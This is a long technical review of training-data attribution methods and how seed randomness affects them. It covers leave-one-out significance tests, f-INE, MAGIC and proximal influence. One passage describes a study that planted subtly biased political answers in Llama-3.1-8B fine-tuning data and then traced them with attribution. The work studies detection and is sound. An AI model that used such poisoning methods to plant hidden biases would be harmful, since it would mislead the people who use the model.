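Two proposals compare an example's effect with the variation between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues use a significance test to decide which leave-one-out effects to trust. *f-INE*, by Subhodip Panda and four colleagues, includes the comparison in its definition of influence. Under this definition, an example is influential to the extent that someone who sees the outcome of a training run could tell whether the example was in the data.

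### The leave-one-out effect as a random variable

Nguyen and colleagues treat the leave-one-out effect on the query loss as a random variable, because both models in the comparison are random draws. Earlier work recommended averaging attribution scores over several runs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the variance is also needed, because an average effect of 0.01 means little if single effects have a standard deviation of 1. Estimated effects vary too. An influence function evaluated at ten trained models gives ten different scores, and their variance helps show whether their average differs from zero by more than chance.

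The experiments tested every pair of training example and query, so they used very small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three classes of MNIST, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. The main model was a network with two convolutional layers. Setting the weight of an example's loss to zero removed it without changing the rest of each batch. With ten runs on the full training set and ten more for each removed example, the MNIST experiment alone needed 1,510 training runs.

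Each run supplied checkpoints from its last five epochs (passes over the data), giving 50 sets of weights with the example and 50 without. The ten runs had different initial weights in one version of the experiment, and the same initial weights but different data shuffling in the other.

For each pair, a test produced a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average were zero. Researchers conventionally call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The table gives averages over all pairs for the actual leave-one-out effect and three estimates of it. The gradient cosine is gradient similarity divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths.

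| Data, and what varied | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Gradient similarity | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often dominates the true effect, and that the initial weights contribute more of this noise than the batches do. The second conclusion is less certain for CIFAR-10, because the appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for the batch-only experiment. Judging by one caption, the higher figure may come from the final checkpoints alone.

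### The test behind the p-values

The p-values come from a t-test, which divides the average effect $\bar\tau$ by its standard error. With 50 models on each side, there are $50^2 = 2{,}500$ differences between a model trained without the example and one trained with it. Nguyen and colleagues compute the variance $s^2$ of all these differences and divide it by 2,500, so that, apart from the sign,

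$$t = \frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{s^2 / 2500}} = \frac{\bar\tau}{s/50}.$$

This would be right for 2,500 independent measurements, but the differences all reuse the same 100 models. If those models were independent, the standard error would be $s/\sqrt{50}$, about seven times as large as in the formula. Checkpoints from the same run are also closely related. If each run's five checkpoints count as one model, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{10}$, about 16 times as large as in the formula.

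With such a small standard error, the test should report significant effects even where none exist. If no example had any effect, a correct test would return p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the runs with and without the example were also independent, the printed formula would return p-values averaging about 0.09 with 50 independent models on each side and 0.04 with ten. Between 78% and 90% of the examples would be wrongly judged to have a significant effect.

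The reported averages are very different from this. The CIFAR-10 average of 0.692 is higher than the average a correct test would give even if nothing had any effect, and real effects could only lower that average.

Something must therefore be raising the p-values. The most likely cause is that the runs with and without an example started from the same initial weights. Such runs end with similar losses, so most of the noise cancels out of the average difference, but not out of $s$, which also compares runs from different starting points. A correlation above 0.99 between matched runs would produce an average p-value of 0.692 even if no example had an effect. Alternatively, the experiments may have used a different calculation from the printed one.

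If the shared initial weights are responsible, the test is too conservative, and a test on the matched differences might detect many effects that this one misses. Either way, the figures are not the probabilities they are supposed to be, and can serve at most as a rough index of the size of the average effect relative to the spread between models.

The low value of 0.025 for MNIST is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues take it to mean that almost every training image consistently influences almost every test image. But if the runs with and without an example were shuffled independently, the formula would give between 0.04 and 0.09 even without any influence, and 0.025 is not far below that range.

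They also report that p-values fall as they take more checkpoints from each run, which they interpret as greater stability. But the formula would lower the p-values anyway, because going from one checkpoint per run to five raises the number of models from 10 to 50, which cuts the standard error to a fifth even if the extra checkpoints are nearly identical.

Even a correct test would have a drawback, because a high p-value can mean either that the effect varies too much for its average to be clear or that the example reliably has no effect. In the second case, the attribution "this example did not matter" is trustworthy but would fail the test.

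### Larger datasets and larger models

For MNIST training sets of 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 images, the average p-values for leave-one-out effects were 0.058, 0.421, 0.714, 0.675, 0.331 and 0.374, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues say the p-value rises at first because there are more ways to fill the batches, and later falls because every score is small in a larger dataset. The second explanation is incomplete, since smaller effects lower the p-value only if the noise shrinks even faster.

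On CIFAR-10, with 100 to 600 images, the average p-values stayed between 0.54 and 0.70 with no clear trend. The conclusion in the paper's appendix, that dataset size and p-values are unrelated, fits these figures better than the account in the main text. On the complete MNIST training set of 60,000 images, the average over a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.761.

The paper also reports that reliability falls as models become more complex. On MNIST, the average rises from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer. But according to the appendix, the three-layer runs had different initial weights, while the two-layer runs that gave 0.025 differed only in their batches. When the initial weights vary in both, adding the third layer hardly changes the average, which goes from 0.331 to 0.370 on MNIST and from 0.692 to 0.687 on CIFAR-10.

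The comparison with the transformer holds the source of randomness fixed, but the transformer differed in more than complexity. It started from pretrained weights, and training changed only about 600,000 weights in small added layers, slightly fewer than in the three-layer network. It classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 36% for the two-layer network. A model that already recognises most objects may depend very little on any one of 500 training images. Its high p-values could therefore come from weak effects as easily as from amplified noise.

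### Estimates that do not match retraining

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average estimate for each pair with the average leave-one-out effect and found no correlation for any method they tested. The estimates did agree with the change in query loss after one additional training step on the example. They call this step a local change to a finished model, whereas retraining is a global change that can alter the whole course of training.

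This explanation is reasonable, but noise in the leave-one-out averages could also have hidden a real relationship. Suppose a typical effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. With ten independent runs with the example and ten without, even a perfect predictor of the true average effects would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.22. Matched initial weights should raise this figure by an unknown amount. With hundreds of seeds, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a strong correlation.

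*LoRIF* gives a further reason to doubt that local and global effects are so unrelated. It describes a "tail-patch" test, which takes one gradient step, at the end of training, on the examples that a method ranks highest for a query and measures how much the query's probability rises. On GPT-2 small, methods with a higher tail-patch score also had a higher LDS, which depends on retraining from scratch. The exception was representation similarity, which does not use gradients. This relationship holds across methods, so individual examples could still have quite different local and global effects.

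The estimates matched the leave-one-out effects better in spread than in average. Pairs with highly variable leave-one-out effects also tended to have highly variable estimates, except with the gradient cosine. This could be useful because estimating the spread of an influence function takes only models trained on the full dataset. However, part of the match may arise simply because a query that some models get badly wrong has both a variable loss and, in those models, a large gradient.

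Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues mainly recommend using attribution only for low-noise pairs and evaluating new methods on them. Such pairs were rare. They appeared in every experiment with convolutional networks but were almost absent with the transformer. Among pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05, estimated and actual effects correlated more strongly than among all pairs, but still weakly.

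The improvement may partly reflect how the pairs were chosen. The same runs were used to select pairs and to measure their effects, so the selection favours pairs whose effects were overestimated by chance. Even a correct test at the 5% level would select about 12,500 of the 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs if no effects existed. These false positives would also be unevenly distributed. Vary and colleagues point out that all queries share each training run, so their noise is correlated, and an unusual set of retrainings can make one example look influential for many queries at once. Selecting pairs with half of the seeds and evaluating them with the other half would remove the selection bias.

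In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the training images and ranked all the images by each one's estimated influence on itself, a common way to find such errors. The share of wrong labels near the top of the list varied widely among 50 trained models, so anyone using a single model would be relying on luck. Averaging the scores over models avoids this by giving a single ranking.

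### Could an observer tell?

A p-value is a poor measure of how influential an example is because it depends on how many models one trains. With enough runs, any effect that isn't exactly zero becomes statistically significant. Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily one can tell a training run with the example from one without it, which does not depend on the number of runs.

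Imagine that someone flips a coin, trains a model with or without the example accordingly, and shows an observer the measurement. The observer must say which it was. Let $P$ be the distribution of the measurement with the example and $Q$ the distribution without it. The observer can make a type I error, which is to declare the example missing when it was there, or a type II error, which is to declare it present when it was missing. A more cautious observer makes fewer errors of the first type and more of the second. The trade-off curve records the best available compromise:

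$$f(\alpha) = \text{the lowest type II error rate of any test whose type I error rate is at most } \alpha.$$

If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the observer can only guess, and $f(\alpha) = 1 - \alpha$. If they do not overlap, $f(\alpha) = 0$. Between these extremes, a lower curve means more influence. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how well an observer can detect whether someone's record was in a dataset. That limit must hold for every possible dataset, whereas influence concerns only the dataset being studied.

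The full distribution of a training example's effect can matter when choosing which data to remove. Panda and colleagues describe two examples that seem to harm a model. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is the same. Removing the first is more likely to help someone who will retrain once, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second, because the chance that at least one run gets the larger gain is 52% with seven runs and 90% with 22.

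The trade-off curves reflect this conflict only if accuracy also varies between seeds. Without that noise, an observer could always detect the first removal but only sometimes the second, so the first example would be more influential at every point of the curve. If accuracy instead varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, an observer who accepts a 0.1% false-alarm rate detects the first removal in 0.5% of cases and the second in 9.8%. At a 30% false-alarm rate, the observer detects the first in 49% of cases and the second in 37%. The curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every false-alarm rate.

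### From a curve to one number

A curve for every training example would be unwieldy, and curves that cross don't give a ranking. Panda and colleagues therefore reduce the curve to a single number $\mu$. An example has Gaussian influence $\mu$ if telling $P$ from $Q$ is exactly as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from one with the same spread and mean $\mu$. In terms of the two error rates,

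$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(f(\alpha)),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. If $P$ and $Q$ are themselves normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the size of $\mu$ is the mean shift divided by $\sigma$. A trade-off curve has no sign, because the best test can look for unusually high or unusually low values, so the sign has to come from the direction of the shift.

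The invented example at the start, with an effect of two percent of the standard deviation between seeds, has $\mu = 0.02$. In a significance test with $R$ independent runs on each side, the expected t-statistic is about $\mu\sqrt{R/2}$. For a test with ten runs on each side to find a significant effect more often than not, $\mu$ must be at least about 0.9, almost a full standard deviation.

Dividing by the noise makes influences comparable between queries and shows when an effect is too small to notice in one retraining. But for one query, $\sigma$ is nearly the same whichever example is left out, so ranking the training examples by $\mu$ gives the same order as ranking them by mean influence. This loses most of what the curve added. The two harmful examples in the illustration would tie again if $\mu$ depended only on their average gains.

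Panda and colleagues justify the reduction with two theorems. The first shows that if an example has Gaussian influence $\mu$ on each of $k$ training steps, its influence on the whole run is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$, because the signal grows by a factor of $k$ and the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The second is a version of the central limit theorem. As the number of steps grows, the combined curve approaches a Gaussian one if each step's contribution becomes negligible while the total stays finite. They conclude that the final curve in machine learning will always have this form.

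That conclusion is too strong. The theorems combine the evidence from all the steps, as if the observer had seen every intermediate model. The final query loss is one number that depends only on the final weights, and the proof doesn't show that its two distributions are normal with equal spread. Later steps can also undo the effect of earlier ones. If an example has an influence of 0.1 on each of 100 steps, the upper limit for the whole run is 1, but its influence on the final loss could be anything from 0 to 1. Ranking examples by their influence on single steps therefore ranks them by upper limits on their influence on the final loss. The conference poster for *f-INE* defines influence as a bound on the curve, whereas the paper defines it as the curve itself.

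Pure changes in spread show what gets lost. Suppose that the measurement is a standard normal with the example and has a standard deviation of 1.5 without it, as in the earlier comparison of mean, variance and Wasserstein influence. An observer who declares the example missing whenever the measurement exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ has error rates that convert to

$$\mu_\lambda = \lambda - \frac{\lambda}{1.5} = \frac{\lambda}{3}.$$

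This value is 0 at the centre, 1 at a threshold of 3, and −1 at a threshold of −3. No single $\mu$ describes the change, and even its sign depends on the threshold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found MNIST training images whose removal changes the variance but barely changes the mean, so the problem also occurs with real data.

### Estimating it without retraining

The *f-INE* algorithm avoids retraining by collecting many values from one run. Instead of the query loss, it uses the inner product between the query's gradient and the gradients of a batch, which approximates how much a training step on that batch would lower the query loss. It works as follows:

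1. Train a model on the full dataset, and train a second model on the same data from different initial weights.
2. After each epoch, draw a random batch that does not contain the example, add the example to it, and compute the average inner product with the query's gradient.
3. Do the same for another random batch, this time without adding the example.
4. Subtract from both results a matching average from the second model, to remove trends common to all training.
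5. At the end, compare the two lists of values. Compute the error rates for every possible threshold, convert each pair of rates into a $\mu$, and return the one furthest from zero.

Computation grows with the number of epochs, examples and weights, as it does for TracIn, an older method that sums gradient products over checkpoints. The paper calls the procedure a single training run, although it involves training two models.

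The main difficulty is that both lists come from models trained with the example. Step 3 leaves the example out of one batch during measurement, but earlier training on it has already affected the weights. The lists therefore show whether adding the example to a batch changes the direction of the next step, a local effect that Nguyen and colleagues distinguish from retraining. They do not sample the retraining distributions with and without the example. Values within each list vary because the batches differ and training progresses. If the seed led training to an unusual solution, all the later values would be affected, and the lists alone could not show that the solution was unusual.

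One example also has little effect on the average of a batch. Suppose its inner product with the query is three standard deviations above the mean for the dataset. Adding it to a batch of 64 moves the average by 3/65 of a standard deviation, while the average varies by about 1/8 of a standard deviation from batch to batch. Dividing the shift by this variation gives a $\mu$ of about 0.37, before counting any variation over the course of training.

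With 100 values in each list, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 at a central threshold and 0.30 at a threshold that only 5% of the values exceed. Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates inflates the score, so even an example with no effect scores some way from zero. The formula returns infinity at thresholds beyond all the values in one list, and the printed algorithm doesn't handle this case.

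Step 4, as the paper prints it, is also asymmetric. The second model's average comes from the batch that includes the example, so chance features of that batch partly cancel out of the first list but not out of the second, which uses another batch. The second list could therefore be wider even if the example made no difference, and the calculation with $\lambda/3$ shows how a difference in width alone produces a large score.

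### What the algorithm found

Panda and colleagues first show how much other scores can depend on the order of the training data. They trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, changing only which of two images came first. The influence function's score for one of these images was 8.65 under one order and 3.42 under the other. With their own algorithm, the scores were 2.76 and 2.44.

They then compared the sets of images each method selected under different seeds. Their consistency score is the number of images two sets share divided by the number in either, averaged over pairs of runs.

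| Method | Consistency across seeds |
|---|---|
| *f-INE* | 0.938 |
| TRAK | 0.736 |
| Influence function | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 0.564 |

A score of 0.938 means that two sets of 100 images share about 97, and a score of 0.564 means they share about 72, so the gain in stability is large.

The gain did not carry over to finding errors. When Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the MNIST images, their algorithm found only 0.05% more of the errors than TracIn, the least consistent method in the table. It beat influence functions by 3.8% and TRAK by 13.9%. On CIFAR-10 it was again level with TracIn and beat the other two by at least 10%.

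The most ambitious test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Panda and colleagues took LIMA, a small set of instructions with example answers, and added 50 instructions with answers subtly hostile to Joe Biden and 50 with answers subtly hostile to abortion. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the share of negative answers to ten test questions by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. They then ranked the training data by influence on those questions, using 100 checkpoints from each of three runs.

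Their algorithm placed more than 60% of the 50 Biden instructions in the top fifth of the ranking. LESS, a variant of TracIn adapted to language models, placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20%. The result held for both topics and at various cut-offs, which is evidence that the algorithm can help with cleaning data. The experiment doesn't test the definition of influence, since no one retrained the model without the highest-ranked instructions to see whether the hostility went away. It also compares the algorithm with only one other attribution method.

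Panda and colleagues attribute their algorithm's advantage to its use of the whole distribution of gradient similarities, and illustrate this with a planted story about Biden's childhood. LESS gave the story a score of 0.04 because the two lists of similarities, from batches with and without the story, had nearly the same average. Their algorithm gave it 2.64 because one list had a long tail of high values that the other lacked. But by the paper's definitions, the long tail was in the list from batches *without* the story. Adding one text to a batch of 64 can hardly remove such a tail, so the tail more likely came from the other texts in those batches. The algorithm was right to flag the story, but possibly did so because of those other texts.

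### Stable scores can be wrong

Gradient cosine in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments shows how a stable estimate can mislead. On MNIST with varying initial weights, its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the actual leave-one-out effects. Nguyen and colleagues call the estimate overconfident and warn against methods that are far more stable than the effect they are meant to estimate. This may be because dividing by the lengths of the gradients removes much of what differs between runs. The remaining score largely reflects how similarly the network processes the two images, so two pictures of the same digit score as similar under every seed, whether or not removing one would change the prediction for the other.

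Notation from Vary and colleagues makes the distinction precise. Let $F$ be the true average outcome over training runs. Write an attribution method's prediction as $G + \gamma$, where $G$ is its average and $\gamma$ is its own noise, which comes from the particular model it examined or from random shortcuts in the calculation. The error is then

$$(G - F) + \gamma.$$

A consistency score measures only $\gamma$. Averaging predictions over several models shrinks $\gamma$ but does not change $G - F$. A method that assigned each example an arbitrary number would have perfect consistency if it returned the same number in every run.

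*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces models for tabular data back to the synthetic tasks they were trained on and measures how stable the task rankings are when the seed or checkpoint changes. Influence functions scored 0.85, TracIn 0.80, TRAK 0.78 and representation similarity 0.70, where higher means more stable. But influence functions and TracIn can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks matter, because they define influence differently.

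Panda and colleagues also measure stability by dividing the standard deviation of an example's score over three runs by the absolute value of its average. By this measure, their scores vary 64% less than those of LESS over the full dataset. This measure has an additional weakness, because the ratio becomes very large when the average is close to zero, as it should be for most examples in a large dataset. An algorithm that always returns the estimate furthest from zero seldom produces such averages, so the measure favors it regardless of how well it ranks the data.

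A convincing test would compare the estimated $\mu$ of an example or group of examples with the value obtained by retraining many models with and without it. This is feasible on a dataset as small as Nguyen and colleagues' 150 MNIST images, and it would show whether values collected within one run can substitute for differences between runs.

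## The opposing view that attribution should explain one training run

A retraining distribution covers every model that a dataset might have produced, but a company usually deploys only one. If that model is used to deny someone a loan or reproduces a photographer's picture, the dispute will be about how the training data affected that particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that attribution should address such cases by fixing all the random choices of the training run that produced the model.

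Distributional influence can miss an effect. Suppose the query loss is 1 under half of all seeds and 2 under the other half, and that removing one example swaps the two groups. The retraining distribution stays the same, so mean, variance and Wasserstein influence are all zero, even though removing the example changes the loss by 1 under every seed. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) makes the related objection that methods based on retraining give the same scores for every model a learning algorithm produces, so they can't explain any particular one.

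Averaging over shuffled data orders also hides how a text's influence depends on when the model saw it. This matters for large language models, which often see each text only once. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out that the influence function gives two copies of a text the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. They estimated influence within a single run of Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Influence was briefly high at the start, low for a long stretch, then rose again towards the end. Choosing better batches during only the first 4% of training brought about half the benefit of choosing them throughout.

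### Differentiating through a fixed run

Let $\xi_0$ stand for the random choices of the actual run, and give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss throughout training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting $w_i = 0$ removes example $i$. With $\xi_0$ fixed, the measurement depends only on the weights,

$$f(w) = m(\theta(w, \xi_0)),$$

and single-model attribution means predicting $f$. Ilyas and Engstrom motivate this by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome over seeds, and the other is the variance across seeds, which no attribution method can reduce. Fixing the seed makes that variance zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

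Their method, MAGIC, uses a first-order estimate,

$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(\mathbf{1}),$$

but computes the derivatives exactly, through every step of the run, with an algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Train the model once and save some checkpoints.
2. Compute how the measurement depends on the final state of training, which includes the model's weights and anything else the optimizer stores.
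3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, compute how its weight affected the measurement through that update, and add the result to the example's score.
4. Compute how the measurement depends on the state before the update, and repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

Unrolled differentiation, as described earlier, carries the effect of one example forward to every possible measurement. Running it backwards gives the scores of all examples for one measurement.

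A model with one weight shows the arithmetic. The weight starts at 0, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, and training takes two steps of size 0.1, first on the example 5 and then on the example 1. The weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.55, and this final weight is the measurement. The second update contributed 0.05, which is the score of the example 1. That update also multiplied the existing weight by 0.9, so the score of the example 5 is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Removing the 5 should therefore leave $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$, and retraining without it gives the same value. Removing both examples should leave 0.05, but the true result is 0, because adding the scores leaves out the interaction between the examples.

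Step 3 needs the model's state at every training step, and storing all of these states would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that REPLAY rebuilds each missing state by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

### The smoothness it needs

The estimate can work only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in one example's weight should then roughly double the change in the measurement. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth.

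The Adam optimizer, which is used to train most language models, causes one difficulty. It divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Adding a small constant inside the root solves this if the constant is the right size. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested several values on a language model with 86 million weights that was learning arithmetic. With no constant, the scores overflowed. A constant of $10^{-6}$ gave accurate scores for short stretches of training, while $10^{-4}$ stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

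Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out any data the model saw before that point. Both workarounds weaken the claim that MAGIC explains the deployed model. If a company's training procedure wasn't smooth, MAGIC can only explain a different run that used a modified procedure.

### Accuracy and cost

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the original random choices, and computing the LDS. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing method about 0.25. For Google's language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's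 accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, as expected of a first-order estimate.

These remarkable results depend on fixing the seed. Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 for random halves of the data. If effects are additive, removing 1% of the data instead of half makes the variance from the data about 25 times smaller, which raises the ratio to about 87. With fresh seeds, even a perfect predictor of average outcomes would then have a correlation of only about 0.11 with single retrainings. The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC therefore favors MAGIC, since people usually use those methods to predict averages.

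For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query, so 1,000 queries take as long as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the time for the other two methods hardly grows. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce MAGIC's time in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so they measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate each query's scores from those.

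Long training runs are harder to attribute. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to all 30,518 steps of their 86-million-weight model, the quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. That is a factor of about 1.6 over 100 steps, but roughly $10^{59}$ over the whole run. This is far more than a 32-bit number can hold, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth removed the overflow, but the scores then had an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 under two seeds, no better than chance with the 12 subsets tested. Over windows of 100 steps in a slightly larger model, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. So far, the near-perfect predictions come from a short training run, fine-tuning and short windows, not from a full pre-training run of a language model.

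Removing a single example may also be harder to predict than removing 1% of the data. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a lower-compute method with the effects of actually removing single examples in a fixed run. For a small network on MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.21 at 0.001. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example appeared. Some of the error may come from approximations that MAGIC doesn't use.

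### Starting from the finished model

MAGIC requires the initial weights, every batch and the exact training code. Someone who downloads a published model has none of these, so they can't find out what an example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues argue that attribution must then measure something still available, which is how sensitive the finished model is to the example.

Their standard for this is further training. Starting from the final weights $\hat\theta$, one continues training with and without the example and compares the results:

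$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[m(\hat\theta + \Delta(D \setminus z, \xi)) - m(\hat\theta + \Delta(D, \xi))\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, and $\xi$ is the random data order of the additional training. Most models haven't fully converged and would change with any further training, so the formula subtracts the result of continuing on all the data. The expectation makes this a hybrid approach, because it averages over the randomness of the further training but keeps the randomness that produced the original model fixed. Wei and colleagues used 100 seeds, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

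Sensitivity and contribution can be very different. In the earlier case of a single weight that starts at 0 and a single training example at 5, the example contributed everything. But the sensitivity is zero, because continuing training without the example leaves no data to move the weight from 5. Wei and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Scores from gradient similarity and influence functions matched the effects of further training to varying degrees, but on two small regression datasets they were nearly uncorrelated with the effects of retraining from scratch.

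Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had earlier identified a still more local question. They define the proximal Bregman response function as the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(\theta, \hat\theta\big) - \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2.$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last keeps the weights close to their existing values. When the model is just the average of 100 numbers and $\lambda = 0$, the solution is exactly the average without $z$. In a deep network, the solution is a nearby model that fits $z$ less well but otherwise behaves as much like the existing one as possible.

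Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST. For each network, they removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence function's predictions with three kinds of ground truth. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
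| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, so the middle column is mostly noise, but the other two are clear enough. The retraining from scratch began from the same initial weights as the original model, so different starting points alone don't explain the influence function's failure there. The influence function can fail to predict the effect both within a run and in a fresh one.

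Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but someone who asks why a model behaves as it does has little reason to care about the proximal objective for its own sake. An example that steered the model early in training but that the model now fits easily would receive a very low influence score.

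| Approach | What it holds fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional influence | The training procedure | How would the range of possible models change without the example? |
| MAGIC | The whole run | How would this run have ended without the example? |
| Further training | The finished model | How would this model change, on average, if training continued without the example? |
| Proximal objective | The finished model and, as far as possible, its predictions | Which nearby model fits the example less well? |

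### How to pair runs

Even perfect knowledge of the retraining distributions with and without an example would not reveal its effect in one run. That depends on which run without the example corresponds to which run with it. If the measurement has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and the paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

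Suppose both distributions are standard normal, so the example has no distributional influence. The difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if the runs are independent and $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ if their correlation is 0.9. Assuming the differences are also normal, removing the example changes the measurement by more than 1 in 48% of independent pairs but only 2.5% of correlated pairs.

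Medical trials have the same difficulty, since they measure a drug's average effect but can't show what would have happened to one patient without it. Unlike a patient's treatment, a training run can be repeated with the same seed, but the seed only initializes a random number generator and doesn't keep the rest of the run fixed when an example is removed. Shuffling 49,999 examples with the seed that once shuffled 50,000 can give an entirely different order. Even if the remaining examples stay in the same order, deleting one moves every later example forward by one place, so all the later batches change.

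Researchers avoid this by choosing a rule. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* follows *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) in dropping the example from its own batch and leaving the other batches unchanged. MAGIC does much the same by setting the example's weight to zero. In their further training, Wei and colleagues instead subtract a small multiple of the example's loss from the loss on every batch, partly because the batch an example appears in is random.

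The rule can even determine whether removing an example raises or lowers the model's final weight. In the two-step run on the examples 5 and 1, giving the 5 zero weight lowers the model's final weight from 0.55 to 0.10. If the 1 instead moves up to the first step and the next example, a 9, fills the second, the final weight rises to 0.99. In a long run, a single extra example matters much less, but moving the later examples up changes thousands of batches.

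"The same run without this example" is therefore partly a convention. Giving the example zero weight is the most natural choice because it removes only the example's own contribution, and MAGIC's score of 0.96 shows that runs paired in this way can stay close enough for a derivative to predict the difference. But a company that removed a photographer's pictures and retrained would probably let other examples fill the gaps in the batches. MAGIC's prediction may not hold for that run, even with the old seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspected this problem in their image experiment.

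### Accidents of the seed

Defenders of the distributional view can reply that data should not get credit for effects that come from the random seed. Suppose two photographers submit nearly identical pictures, and batch order happens to make one picture influential and the other redundant. Paying the photographers by their influence in that run would make their pay a matter of chance. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) similarly states that scores must be fairly independent of the initial weights to be useful. In its experiments on two image datasets, leave-one-out scores from runs that differed in initial weights, data order or batch size had average correlations below 0.15.

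The reply has force, but it must be precise about what counts as accidental. Fixing the seed already cancels any luck that affects the runs with and without the example equally. The remaining difference is the example's average effect plus a run-specific part, which depends on how much the example matters under that seed. The run-specific part is still an effect of the data, but it wouldn't recur under another seed.

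Most of the variation in attribution scores can be specific to one training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of 512 tokens under different seeds, and the rankings correlated at between 0.00 and 0.08. If the scores were exact, this correlation would be roughly the share of their variance that comes from the average effect across runs, so more than 90% would be specific to the run. Inaccurate scores would also lower the correlation, but scores from similar windows predicted the results of retraining fairly well within their own runs. A block's score can therefore be accurate for one model but nearly useless for a model trained with a different seed.

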